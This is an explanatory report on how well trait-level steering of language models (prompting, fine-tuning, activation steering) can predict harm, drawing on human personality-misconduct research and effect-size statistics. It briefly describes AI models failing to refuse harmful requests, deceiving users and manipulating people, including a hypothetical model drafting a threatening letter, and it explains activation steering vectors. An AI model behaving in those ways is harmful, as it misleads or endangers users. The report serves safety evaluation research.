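# How well trait-level steering can be expected to predict harmful behavior in AI systems

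## What it means for a trait to predict harmful behavior

Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, differ in manner as well as ability. Some are blunt, for example, while others flatter the user. Developers now shape these differences on purpose, partly to please users and partly for safety. The safety reasoning is that a model that is honest or considerate in general should also do less harm in situations nobody tested. According to Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training*, Anthropic, which makes Claude, added a stage of "character training" with Claude 3 in 2024. Trait-level steering is any intervention that aims to change a broad trait of a model rather than one specific behavior.

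If a developer makes a model measurably more honest or less callous, the practical question is how much less often it should be expected to help with a crime, lie to a user or pressure someone into a decision. Research on people is an obvious starting point for an estimate, since psychologists have long studied how personality correlates with misconduct and have found modest links. But it is difficult to apply those figures to a model.

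A trait is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, such as conscientiousness or callousness, and a system doesn't need an inner life to have one. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, define character as "a set of stable behavioural dispositions", and on their view even a system that rigidly follows fixed rules has a character. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, test for traits in AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task step by step. They check whether a model's average on a behavior stays consistent when they split its runs on a task in half, and whether models that show more of the behavior on one task also show more of it on others. They also require that models differ enough from one another relative to how much each varies from run to run. A model that is curt on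 only one benchmark doesn't have curtness as a trait, because the behavior doesn't carry over to other tasks.

### Ranking, forecasting and intervention

The claim that a trait such as honesty predicts harmful behavior can be about ranking, forecasting, or intervention. As a claim about ranking, it means that models with low honesty scores misbehave more often than models with high scores. As a claim about forecasting, it means that a signal of honesty, measured while a model is producing a response, can be used to predict that the response will be harmful. As a claim about intervention, it means that raising a model's honesty lowers its rate of harm.

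A company choosing between models needs the ranking claim to be true, and a company that wants a monitor to stop bad responses needs the forecasting claim to be true. Steering depends on the intervention claim, which must cover the direction of the effect as well as its size, because raising a desirable trait could in principle increase harm.

A trait can predict which individuals behave a certain way without predicting what happens when the trait is changed in one of them. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024) explain in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* that people who type faster typically make fewer errors, because good typists are both quick and accurate. An employer who wants few errors could sensibly hire by speed. But forcing any one typist to go faster produces more errors, the opposite of what the comparison between typists would suggest.

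A trait can predict harmful behavior even when changing the trait would not change the behavior. Suppose the developers who invest most in honesty training also invest most in training their models to refuse dangerous requests. Honesty scores would then rank models fairly well by how often they comply with such requests, but prompting one of those models to be more honest might not change how often it complies. The same can be true when forecasting what a single model is about to do. A model that is about to draft a threatening letter may already be writing in a callous tone, so a measure of callousness would rise before the threat appears. Removing the callous tone may only make the letter polite, with the threat still in it.

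Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* that for a pattern across individuals to match the pattern within one of them, every individual must follow the same statistical model, and the statistical properties of the process must not change over time. Statisticians call a process that meets both conditions ergodic. AI models from different companies, with different data and safety training, are unlikely to meet the first condition.

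Correlations are still useful evidence. Borsboom and Haslbeck point out that the evidence that smoking causes cancer comes largely from comparisons between people, not from experiments. A correlation rules out some causal explanations but not others. With language models, though, experiments are easy. Anyone who can run the model can change the trait and count the harmful behaviors, so there is little excuse for guessing the effect of an intervention from a ranking.

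### Correlation and standardized difference

Most results in this area are reported using two statistics. The correlation, r, describes how closely two measures move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with the other, so an r of 0.3 corresponds to 9%. For this report, it is more useful to interpret r in terms of standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from the mean. If a trait and an outcome correlate at r, individuals one standard deviation above average on the trait are, on average, r standard deviations from the average on the outcome.

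The standardized difference, d, compares two groups. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the standard version for two separate samples:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s, where s = √{[(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)}

M₁ and M₂ are the averages of the two groups, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are their sizes. The expression for s pools the two standard deviations into one.

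Suppose a hundred people who have never taken a certain course average 50 on a callousness scale from 0 to 100, a hundred who have taken it average 45, and the standard deviation in both groups is 10. Then d = (50 − 45)/10 = 0.5. The groups overlap heavily, and a randomly chosen person who hasn't taken the course scores higher than one who has only about 64% of the time. With groups of equal size, a d of 0.5 corresponds to an r of about 0.24. By a common convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but Lakens calls these values arbitrary and notes that an intervention that reliably lowered suicide rates with a d of 0.1 would matter a great deal.

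A correlation measured in people usually can't be used to calculate how much steering a trait will change a model's behavior. Suppose, for illustration, that callousness and misconduct correlate at 0.3 among people. To conclude that lowering a model's callousness by one standard deviation would lower its misconduct by 0.3 standard deviations, a developer would have to assume that the correlation reflects a causal effect, which the typing example shows is not safe to assume. The developer would also have to assume that "one standard deviation" means the same thing for a model as for a population of people, which is usually false.

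### Spread among people and spread among runs

The standard deviation in a human study measures how much people differ from one another, but in many model studies it comes from asking one model the same question repeatedly. The answers vary because the model picks its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely ones.

Suppose steering moves a single model from 50 to 45 on the callousness scale, the same five-point drop as for the people on the course. If repeated runs of that model have a standard deviation of 1, then d is 5 instead of 0.5. It is larger only because the model's scores vary less between runs than the people's scores varied between individuals.

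Stahel (2021), in *New relevance and significance measures to replace p-values*, argues that dividing an effect by the spread makes good sense when the spread is natural variation between units. It makes much less sense when the spread includes measurement error, because averaging several measurements would shrink the error and inflate the result. Runs of a model are much like repeated measurements. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, describe variation across runs as noise around a single fixed judgment, and variation across people as real differences between them. For one class of sentences, their model, Llama 3.3 70B, gave the top rating in all 2,400 answers. If two conditions had both produced only top ratings, computing d would have required dividing by zero.

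The spread is narrower in some models than in others. *CogGym* (2026), which compared human and machine answers on cognitive tasks, found that repeated runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recovered 72% of the variability among people, while runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus recovered 10%. The same shift in the average would therefore produce very different values of d in the two models.

Narrow spread in a model's answers can distort d enormously. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, had models answer the questions from 14 psychology experiments and found values of d as high as 21.6 at low temperatures. No effect in the human replication project that supplied the experiments exceeded 2.0. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports a d of 10.98 for a change in average score from 0.525 to 0.866, which is a large improvement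 but not as extraordinary as that d would imply. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) warns that compressed answers can deflate d as well as inflate it. For instance, if nearly all answers are at one end of a scale, the averages have little room to differ.

For their last test, Zhao and colleagues separate the two kinds of spread with the intraclass correlation, which is the variance between models divided by the sum of that variance and the variance among runs of the same model. They accept a behavior as trait-like if the value is at least 0.10, so a behavior can pass even if 90% of its variation, after adjustment for the task and the surrounding software, is among runs of the same model. People are inconsistent too, so this threshold is less lax than it seems. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) cites values of 0.20 to 0.40 for how people express the Big Five personality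 traits from one moment to the next. A personality questionnaire asks about behavior in general, so it averages over most of those moments and mainly measures differences between people.

Correlations raise the same difficulty. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) computes each correlation within a single model, across 54 conditions that vary the temperature, the random seed and the wording of the standing instructions. Such a correlation measures whether the conditions that change a model's description of itself also change its behavior. Kocielnik and colleagues treat it as directly comparable with correlations across people, which seems too generous. The safest figures to report for a steering experiment are the raw ones, in points on the trait scale and percentage points of harm, along with the starting level.

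### Prompts, fine-tuning and activation steering

Lambert lists three ways of changing how a model behaves, in increasing order of effect and effort. The first is prompting, in which the developer places text before the user's request, such as an instruction to be scrupulously honest. Lambert thinks prompting works surprisingly well but is not stable. MacAskill and Davidson count such standing instructions as part of an AI system's character, so changing the prompt can qualify as changing a trait even though it does not change the model itself.

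Fine-tuning changes the model more than the other steering methods do. The developer trains the model further on examples that display the trait, or on pairs of responses in which the better one displays it. This alters the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed during use, so the change is present in every conversation. Fine-tuning also makes it hardest to tell whether the trait caused a change in the rate of harm, because the model also learns from the examples' vocabulary, tone and subject matter, and any of these could be the cause.

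Activation steering lies between the two. At each of its layers a model represents the text so far as long lists of numbers, its activations. Call one such list h. The developer has another list of the same length, v, that points in the direction in which activations tend to move when the trait is present. While the model writes, the developer adds a multiple of v:

h′ = h + αv

Steering adds α times the trait direction v to the activations h, and the model continues from the result, h′. If h were (2, 1), v were (0, 1) and α were 3, h′ would be (2, 4), though real activations have thousands of entries. A positive α pushes the model towards the trait and a negative one pushes it away. The weights do not change, so setting α to zero restores the original model.

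*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) describes how early work computed the steering vector v from the difference between two opposing prompts, and how later work averaged such differences over many examples to get a steadier direction. Researchers use the same kind of comparison to find persona vectors, the directions that correspond to personality traits.

Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train to split a model's activations into many components, only a few of which are active at any moment. These components are called features, and many have a recognizable subject. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and briefly released a version of Claude with that feature turned up. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge. Researchers can use a feature for flattery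 or deceit as v in the same way, if one exists.

The breadth of the steering target matters as well as the method. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) arrange their targets from broad to specific. The broadest is a disposition such as autonomy, the next is a way of showing it through self-directed choice, and the most specific is a requirement that the text include the word "self-authored". Trait-level steering acts at the broadest level, where the developer hopes it will affect behavior that nobody listed. Xu and colleagues grade whether the text expresses the target, stays fluent and follows instructions. These grades can show that the trait changed and that the model still works, but harm has to be measured separately.

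### Failing to refuse, deceiving, manipulating

A model fails to refuse when it helps with a request it should have turned down, such as one for malware. To measure this, researchers send the model a set of harmful requests and have a judge, often another language model, classify each response. The share classified as unsafe is the unsafe-response rate, which many papers call the attack success rate. A model that refused every request would score zero, so the rate means little without a check on how the model responds to harmless requests.

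Deception means leading someone to believe something the model has reason to treat as false. To measure it, experimenters need to know what information the model had, because an honest mistake can look the same as a lie. Manipulation means getting a person to act by bypassing their judgment, through threats, guilt or flattery. It doesn't require false statements, since a blackmailer can tell the truth.

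These outcomes are mostly yes-or-no events, and when such events are rare, d understates the effect, unlike the inflated values above. For example, if a model gives unsafe responses to 2% of harmful requests and an intervention reduces that to zero, d is about 0.2 with equal sample sizes. By convention that is a "small" effect, even though the intervention removed every unsafe response in the test.

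A prediction can also be circular. If a judge scores honesty by counting false statements, the honesty score will predict deception because the two are nearly the same measurement. A less trivial test is whether increasing a model's honesty, as scored in ordinary conversation, makes it less willing to write malware when asked.

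## Personality and workplace misconduct in people

Most of the evidence on how well personality predicts misconduct comes from workplaces, where psychologists have given employees personality questionnaires for decades. They call the misconduct "workplace deviance" or "counterproductive work behavior", and mostly use the two terms interchangeably. *Current Approaches, Typologies and Predictors of Deviant Work Behaviors* (Zappalà, Sbaa et al., 2022) describes the category as anything employees do deliberately that breaks an organization's norms and threatens the organization or the people in it, from long coffee breaks to theft and assault.

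One of the most widely used measures of workplace misconduct is a questionnaire on which employees report how often they have committed each of 19 acts, seven against other people and twelve against the organization. Petty acts are much more common than serious ones, so most high scores probably reflect a lot of petty misconduct. The figures below are therefore limited evidence about serious harm.

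The figures come from meta-analyses, which combine the correlations from many studies into a weighted average.

### The Big Five

The largest synthesis is *Clusters of General Counterproductive Behavior and Associated Personality Profiles* (2026), by Wilmot, Ones and Wiernik. It is a meta-analysis of meta-analyses. The 46 articles it draws on cover more than 1,200 studies and 850,000 people, and relate the Big Five traits to 62 variables, including exam cheating, problem gambling and aggressive driving. Only a small part of that total bears on workplace misconduct in general, for which the pooled correlations are as follows. (Emotional stability is the opposite of neuroticism.)

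| Trait | Samples | People | Raw r | Corrected r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 48 | 15,161 | −0.29 | −0.37 |
| Agreeableness | 41 | 13,280 | −0.28 | −0.36 |
| Emotional stability | 36 | 10,666 | −0.17 | −0.20 |
| Openness | 29 | 8,299 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Extraversion | 29 | 8,173 | −0.05 | −0.07 |

The last column corrects for measurement error. Questionnaire scores contain random noise, which weakens any correlation between them. The standard correction divides the raw correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, where a reliability is the share of the variation in a score that isn't noise:

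corrected r = raw r / √(reliability of trait score × reliability of misconduct score)

If both reliabilities were 0.78, for example, a raw r of −0.29 would become −0.29/0.78, or −0.37. An employer who has only the questionnaire scores should use the raw figure, because those scores contain the noise that the correction removes. The corrected figure estimates the link between the trait itself and the behavior, so it is more relevant to someone who wants to know what changing the trait might do.

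How well "good character" predicts harm depends on which Big Five trait is measured and on the type of harm. For misconduct against other people, Wilmot and colleagues report a corrected correlation of −0.39 for agreeableness and −0.23 for conscientiousness. For misconduct against the organization, conscientiousness is the stronger predictor, at −0.41 compared with −0.32 for agreeableness. Agreeableness has its strongest correlation, −0.46, with antisocial behavior in life generally, such as stealing and bullying.

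Wilmot and colleagues also separate the level of a person's traits, which is the average across all five, from their pattern, which is how high or low each trait is relative to that average. A kind, shy person and an outgoing, ruthless one can have the same average. The researchers measure level's contribution as the share of variation in misconduct that the traits explain when weighted equally, and pattern's contribution as the additional share explained when each trait gets its best weight. They conclude that pattern accounts for most of the explained variation across the behaviors as a whole.

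That conclusion doesn't seem to hold for workplace misconduct in general. The corrected correlations in the table and the correlations among the five traits that Wilmot and colleagues list imply that level accounts for about 13% of the variation in misconduct and pattern for about another 7%. The overall conclusion presumably rests more on behaviors such as heavy drinking and casual sex. Extraverted people tend to do these more and conscientious people less, so an equal-weight average of the traits cancels much of the signal.

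In *The Personality Patterns That Predict Counterproductive Behavior*, a summary of the finding for managers, Wilmot (2026) writes that misconduct risk depends more on how traits "interact in combination" than on low scores on single traits. But the underlying method is ordinary regression, in which each trait contributes separately, so a pattern effect means that the traits deserve unequal weights. It doesn't mean that low agreeableness becomes more dangerous when conscientiousness is also low, which is how most readers would understand "interact". The summary also describes four kinds of "bad apples" (drifters, escapists, rule breakers and bullies), although the analysis clustered behaviors, not people.

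### Honesty-Humility

The Big Five has no separate trait for honesty. The HEXACO model adds one, Honesty-Humility, and rearranges some of the others. *A meta-analysis of the relations between personality and workplace deviance* (Pletzer, Bentvelzen and colleagues, 2019) compared the two models and found that the six HEXACO traits together explained 32% of the variance in workplace deviance, while the Big Five explained 19%. Honesty-Humility had the strongest link to deviance of any trait in either model.

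A follow-up a year later, *Comparing domain- and facet-level relations of the HEXACO personality model* (Pletzer, Oostrom and colleagues, 2020), pooled 29 studies. Honesty-Humility correlated with workplace deviance at −0.35 (−0.42 corrected), across 27 samples and 8,875 people. Conscientiousness correlated at −0.33 (−0.39 corrected). Agreeableness correlated at −0.17 (−0.21 corrected), which is weaker than for Big Five Agreeableness. The other three traits had corrected correlations smaller than 0.10 in magnitude.

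HEXACO questionnaires divide each trait into four narrower facets. The facets of Honesty-Humility are sincerity, fairness, greed avoidance and modesty, and they differ in how strongly they correlate with deviance. The corrected correlation was −0.52 for fairness but −0.25 for greed avoidance. In a separate analysis of nine datasets with 2,570 people, fairness alone explained 18.7% of the variance in deviance, compared with 24.4% for all six broad traits together and 29.0% for all 24 facets.

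In this questionnaire, fairness means a tendency to avoid fraud. Someone who admits to being willing to cheat will often also admit to having cheated at work, so part of the correlation comes from asking nearly the same thing twice. Pletzer and colleagues regard this overlap as a good reason to use the facet, and it is for an employer who wants to predict theft. It is less encouraging for anyone who hopes a broad trait will predict behavior nobody listed, because much of Honesty-Humility's predictive power comes from fairness, the facet that most resembles the outcome. Modesty, which resembles the outcome less, has a corrected correlation of −0.30 with it.

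### The Dark Triad

Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy describe people who manipulate others, feel entitled, or lack remorse, so we would expect these traits to be linked to misconduct. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 245 samples with 43,907 people, from reports published between 1951 and 2011. Counterproductive behavior rose with all three traits. As with the Big Five totals, each result draws on far fewer people than the overall figure, partly because the review also covered job performance. A later meta-analysis, *Narcissism and counterproductive work behavior (CWB)*, notes that O'Boyle and colleagues found narcissism to be the dominant predictor of counterproductive behavior among the three traits. Their narcissism result came from nine samples and 2,708 people.

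A newer paper, *Dark Triad traits and workplace bullying* (Sui, Malik and colleagues, 2026), looked only at people who bully and left out studies of victims. Nine studies had usable numbers. Psychopathy had the strongest pooled correlation with bullying, at 0.53, followed by narcissism at 0.40 and Machiavellianism at 0.35. These are raw correlations, and 0.53 is far higher than anything in the Big Five table.

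The psychopathy figure is an average across only five studies, and the 95% confidence interval for that average runs from 0.28 to 0.71. The prediction interval, which shows where the result of a new study would probably fall, runs from −0.14 to 0.86, so a new study could plausibly find anything from a weak negative correlation to a very strong positive one. One of the five studies, on abusive supervisors, reported a correlation of 0.80, and the other four average about 0.43. The lower number is a better guess for bullying by ordinary employees, though it is based on only four studies.

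A much larger meta-analysis of psychopathy at work, by Lenke Roth and Ute-Christine Klehe, covers 166 samples and 49,350 psychopathy scores. According to *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* (Hedrih, 2026), it too links psychopathy to more counterproductive behavior. The effect came mostly from secondary psychopathy, the impulsive and hostile kind, and less from the cold and calculating kind. If that is right, poor self-control explains much of the behavior that people tend to attribute to callousness.

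Honesty-Humility, one of the six HEXACO traits, predicts workplace misconduct as strongly as the Dark Triad does, with a correlation of −0.42. *Effects of Big Five, HEXACO, and Dark Triad on Counterproductive Work Behaviors* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless concludes that dark traits predict misconduct better than ordinary ones. From 74 studies with 28,377 people, it reports corrected correlations of 0.41 for the Dark Triad, −0.18 for the Big Five and −0.22 for HEXACO. But the figure for each model pools all of its traits, so openness and extraversion dilute the effects of conscientiousness and agreeableness, while all three Dark Triad traits are about treating people badly.

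### What inflates and deflates the correlations

In most of these studies, the same person fills in the personality questionnaire and the misconduct questionnaire, often in one sitting. People who like to present themselves well will claim to be conscientious and deny stealing, and people who are hard on themselves will do the reverse. This creates a negative correlation between conscientiousness and theft even if conscientiousness has no effect on theft.

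Personality traits correlate less strongly with workplace misconduct when someone other than the employee reports the misconduct. In the data of Wilmot and colleagues, the raw correlation for conscientiousness then weakens from −0.29 to −0.15, across 13 samples and 3,332 people. For agreeableness it weakens from −0.28 to −0.18, and for emotional stability from −0.17 to −0.04. Pletzer and colleagues found that timing also matters. Correlations were stronger when employees answered the personality and misconduct questionnaires together than when they answered them at separate times, and Honesty-Humility and its fairness facet were among the scales that accounted for the difference.

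The meta-analyses handle this problem differently. Where a study had both self-ratings and supervisor ratings of misconduct, Miao and colleagues used the self-ratings, on the grounds that these are "more connected with personality traits". They are, but partly because the same person rated both the traits and the misconduct. The correction for measurement error doesn't remove this bias, because it assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. When both scores contain the same bias, the correction enlarges the part of the correlation due to bias along with the rest.

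The lower figures, however, understate the link between traits and misconduct, because supervisors see lateness and rudeness but miss most theft. The correlation also holds up well in one large body of evidence that doesn't use self-reported misconduct. Across 37 samples and 59,076 people, Wilmot and colleagues list a raw correlation of −0.25 between conscientiousness and "irresponsible behavior", which covers disciplinary actions, absence and substance use as recorded by employers or rated by others. Having people report both their traits and their misconduct inflates the usual figures, but it can't account for the whole correlation. Experiments in which people can cheat for money avoid the problem because they don't rely on confessions.

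Correlations between traits and misconduct look weaker when the misconduct is rare. Suppose that a trait correlates at 0.30 with a person's underlying tendency to misbehave, and that only the 5% of people with the strongest tendency do so. A researcher who has only a yes-or-no record of who misbehaved will find a correlation of about 0.14. If only 1% misbehave, it will be about 0.08. The tendency varies smoothly, but the record treats everyone below the cutoff as identical, which discards most of the information about how they differ. The correlation shrinks less with questionnaires that count many petty acts than with records of dismissals or arrests.

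In the data of Wilmot and colleagues, the correlations between self-reported criminality and all five personality traits are within 0.02 of zero. These are probably not ordinary correlations, because their listed spread across five samples is 0.00, and chance alone would produce a spread of about 0.03 in samples of that size. They therefore don't show that personality is unrelated to crime.

Results also vary between studies for reasons other than chance. Meta-analysts describe this variation with an 80% credibility interval, the range that should contain 80% of the true correlations across settings. For workplace misconduct, the interval runs from −0.47 to −0.27 for conscientiousness and, in the data of Pletzer and colleagues, from −0.62 to −0.22 for Honesty-Humility. When other people rate the misconduct, the interval for agreeableness runs from −0.54 to just above zero, so in some workplaces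 disagreeable people may behave no worse than anyone else.

Even the averages depend on technical choices. The corrected figure of −0.36 for agreeableness combines three meta-analyses, one of which contains only three samples. Those samples happened to agree closely, which would have given the small meta-analysis a great deal of weight and weakened the pooled figure to −0.27. Wilmot and colleagues replaced its spread with the spread from the largest of the three meta-analyses, a choice that seems sensible but changed the pooled figure by 0.09.

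Unpublished null results are a lesser worry. Of the 46 meta-analyses, 26 checked for publication bias, and all 26 reported it as absent or negligible. The other 20 reported no check.

The traits that matter most seem to have a correlation of between 0.15 and 0.40 with workplace misconduct. The low end comes from raw correlations with other people's ratings, and the high end from corrected self-reports.

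### From a correlation to a misconduct rate

Changing a trait that has a correlation of r = 0.30 with the tendency to misbehave could remove more than about 9% of the misconduct, even though the trait accounts for only 9% of the variation in that tendency. A worked example shows why.

Assume 5% of people commit some kind of misconduct in a year. Assume also that the underlying tendency to misbehave is normally distributed across people, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that people offend when their tendency exceeds a fixed threshold. For 5% of people to be above it, the threshold has to be 1.645.

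Now take a trait such as callousness that correlates at 0.30 with the tendency, and suppose that the whole correlation is causal. Lowering a person's callousness by one standard deviation then lowers that person's tendency by 0.30. If everyone becomes less callous by k standard deviations, the whole distribution moves down by 0.30 × k, which has the same effect as raising the threshold by that amount:

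new rate = 1 − Φ(1.645 + 0.30 × k)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A shift of one standard deviation lowers the misconduct rate to 1 − Φ(1.945), or 2.6%, a reduction of almost half. A shift of two standard deviations lowers it to 1 − Φ(2.245), or 1.2%, a reduction of three quarters.

The same calculation with correlations from near the two ends of the plausible range gives:

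| Causal r | Starting rate | After 1 SD | After 2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 5% | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| 0.30 | 5% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.42 | 5% | 1.9% | 0.6% |

The effect of a shift also depends on the starting rate. With an r of 0.30, a shift of one standard deviation cuts a 1% rate by more than half, to 0.4%, and a 20% rate by little more than a third, to 12.7%. The proportional effect is larger for rarer behavior because the people who offend are further out in the tail of the distribution, where it thins out faster.

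The 9% figure is misleading because it describes differences between people. When everyone's callousness falls by the same amount, those differences don't change, so callousness still correlates at 0.30 with the tendency to misbehave and still accounts for 9% of its variation. But everyone's tendency to misbehave is now lower, so fewer people cross the threshold.

An employer trying to pick out future offenders can rely only on differences between employees, and differences in callousness predict offending weakly. If 50 of 1,000 employees will offend and the employer flags the 100 with the highest callousness scores, then at an r of 0.30 about 12 of those 100 will offend. The employer will have wrongly flagged the other 88 and missed 38 of the 50 offenders. Dismissing all 100 would reduce the rate of offending among the remaining employees only from 5% to 4.2%, while making all 1,000 employees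 one standard deviation less callous would reduce the rate to 2.6%.

Real screening would probably do worse, because people describe themselves differently when a job depends on it. Across 18 samples in Wilmot and colleagues' data, applying for a job correlates at 0.28 with reporting higher conscientiousness.

A modest correlation makes a trait a poor tool for identifying offenders, but it does not limit how much a large shift in the trait could reduce misconduct. The effect of such a shift depends on the assumptions, above all that the trait causes the misconduct. If half of the correlation came from something else, such as an upbringing that makes people both callous and dishonest, the table's row for 0.15 would apply, and a shift of one standard deviation would reduce the rate only to 3.6%. If none of it were causal, the rate would stay at 5%. If the causal effect ran opposite to the correlation,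 as it does with typing speed and errors, the same shift could raise the rate to 8.9%. The meta-analyses cannot show which case holds, because they pool correlations rather than experiments.

The example also assumes that the shift affects everyone equally and leaves everything else about them unchanged, including their opportunities to misbehave. Its standard deviations measure variation among people, not across repeated runs of one language model.

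The formula may not hold for very large shifts. It gives a rate below 0.1% for a shift of five standard deviations, but almost nobody in the human studies is that far from average on any trait, so the data don't show whether the relationship stays linear, levels off or reverses at that distance.

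## Personality and cheating for money in people

To observe dishonesty directly instead of asking about it, psychologists and economists give people a chance to cheat for real money.

In a typical task, an experimenter offers €5 to anyone who rolls a four with a fair die. Participants roll in private and report whether they got a four, and the experimenter pays everyone who says yes without checking. Anyone who rolled a different number can collect the money by lying, and nobody can prove the lie. Another version uses a coin toss.

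The experimenter can't tell who lied but can estimate how many people were willing to. Let p be the chance of winning honestly, and let d be the share of people who would claim the prize whatever they rolled. Those people all say yes, and everyone else says yes only after a real win:

share who say yes = d + (1 − d) × p

Solving for d gives:

d = (share who say yes − p) / (1 − p)

*Who lies?* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018) reanalyzed 16 studies. In one of them, 210 people had a one-in-four chance of winning €5, and 44% said they had won. So d, the estimated share of losers who lied, is (0.44 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 25%. Of the roughly 92 people who claimed the prize, about 40 were probably lying, but the data don't show which ones.

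A single paid report is therefore a noisy measure of one person's honesty. Ordinary regression doesn't account for the randomness of the die roll, so it underestimates the link between traits and cheating. Heck and colleagues built the formula above into their statistical model and fitted the model to the raw data from all 16 studies (5,002 reports from 4,855 people).

### Which traits predict cheating

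Heck and colleagues estimate that 26% of people were prepared to cheat, with a 95% interval from 19% to 34%. The estimated rate fell sharply as Honesty-Humility rose, from 54% among people two standard deviations below average on the trait to 38% at one below, 15% at one above and 9% at two above.

The researchers report these effects as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 25% chance means odds of one third. Honesty-Humility had an odds ratio of 0.53, so each additional standard deviation of the trait multiplies the odds of cheating by 0.53. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no link.

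The table shows the odds ratios for several traits converted into cheating rates, assuming that 24.6% of people with an average score would cheat. The Honesty-Humility figures imply this 24.6% rate.

| Trait | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Rate at 1 SD below average | Rate at 1 SD above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-Humility | 0.53 (0.47–0.60) | 38% | 15% |
| Agreeableness (Big Five) | 0.75 (0.62–0.89) | 30% | 20% |
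| Openness (Big Five) | 0.80 (0.65–0.97) | 29% | 21% |
| Conscientiousness (Big Five) | 0.85 (0.70–1.03) | 28% | 22% |
| Conscientiousness (HEXACO) | 0.86 (0.77–0.96) | 28% | 22% |
| Agreeableness (HEXACO) | 0.91 (0.82–1.01) | 26% | 23% |
| Emotionality (HEXACO) | 1.02 (0.92–1.14) | 24% | 25% |

The estimates in the Big Five rows are less certain because they draw on only 1,650 reports. Big Five Agreeableness clearly predicts cheating on its own, but its odds ratio moves to 0.97 once the model includes Honesty-Humility. Agreeable people seem to cheat less only because they also tend to be high in Honesty-Humility.

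Conscientiousness barely predicts cheating for money, although it was among the strongest predictors of workplace misconduct. Its small effect shrinks further when the model includes the other HEXACO traits. A likely reason for the difference is that workplace questionnaires count lateness and slacking, which conscientious people avoid for reasons unrelated to honesty, while lying about a die roll doesn't involve laziness. The result is a reason not to assume that a single trait will predict all forms of misconduct equally well.

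Heck and colleagues also tested whether low Honesty-Humility is more dangerous in combination with other traits. The psychologists who developed the HEXACO model had predicted that people low in both Honesty-Humility and Conscientiousness would be doubly inclined to crime. Heck and colleagues themselves predicted that fear would keep anxious people low in Honesty-Humility from lying. They found evidence against both interactions.

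The effect of Honesty-Humility is about as strong for observed cheating as for self-reported misconduct. An odds ratio of 0.53 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.33 with an underlying tendency to cheat, close to the raw correlation of −0.35 with workplace deviance. The behaviors differ too much for an exact comparison, but the similarity suggests that the workplace result wasn't simply a product of people describing themselves consistently. The link was also no weaker in the half of the 16 studies that left at least two weeks between the personality questionnaire and the cheating task, which supports the same conclusion.

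These data also ease the worry about circularity. In the workplace studies, fairness was a much better predictor than modesty, but the fairness questions are nearly about cheating (one is whether the person would steal a million dollars if sure of never getting caught). In the cheating tasks, the two facets were almost equal, with odds ratios of 0.63 for fairness and 0.64 for modesty, and both still predicted cheating when the model included all four facets. The comparison is rough because the questionnaire had only two or three questions per facet. Still, people who think themselves no better than others apparently lie less about dice rolls, which is closer to what a developer hopes for from a broad trait.

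Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck (2024), in *Filling in the missing pieces*, tested traits whose link to cheating earlier work had neglected or left unclear. They gave 1,916 people two paid cheating tasks about five weeks apart and registered their hypotheses before analyzing the data. The dark tetrad (the Dark Triad plus sadism) consistently predicted cheating. Almost all of that effect came from the dark factor of personality, the general willingness to harm others for one's own benefit that the four traits share.

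Neither self-control nor impulsivity was linked to cheating. This fits the weak result for conscientiousness, but not the common view that people cheat because they give in to temptation. "Lie scales", which psychologists use to detect people who present themselves too favorably, also did not predict who would lie for money.

Hilbig and colleagues measured Big Five Agreeableness with six different scales, and only some of them predicted cheating. Adding Honesty-Humility improved the prediction for all six, but none of them improved on the prediction from Honesty-Humility alone. Scales with the same name can evidently measure different things, so a finding about "agreeableness" may depend on which questionnaire the researchers used.

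Smaller studies don't always find the Honesty-Humility effect. *How often do you cheat?* found no difference in the trait between honest and dishonest participants. This is weak evidence against the pooled result, because small studies with noisy measures can easily miss a real effect. Heck and colleagues estimate that a study needs about 3,200 people to have even a 72% chance of getting moderate evidence for or against a small effect.

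### Consistency, and single acts against averages

If traits are stable tendencies, people who cheat on one task should also cheat on similar tasks later. Psychologists have long doubted that this holds for dishonesty, because they thought circumstances decide who cheats. In *Cheat, cheat, repeat*, Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction by measuring dishonesty three times, up to three years apart, with a different task each time. They also varied whether people could gain money or avoid tedious work by lying, and how much.

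They found "strong consistency" in most cases. Scores on Honesty-Humility and on the dark factor were related both to whether people cheated and to how consistently they did. The 1,916 participants appear to be the same people Hilbig and colleagues studied, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. The tasks also closely resembled one another, and someone who reliably lies about coin tosses may or may not cheat on taxes or on a spouse.

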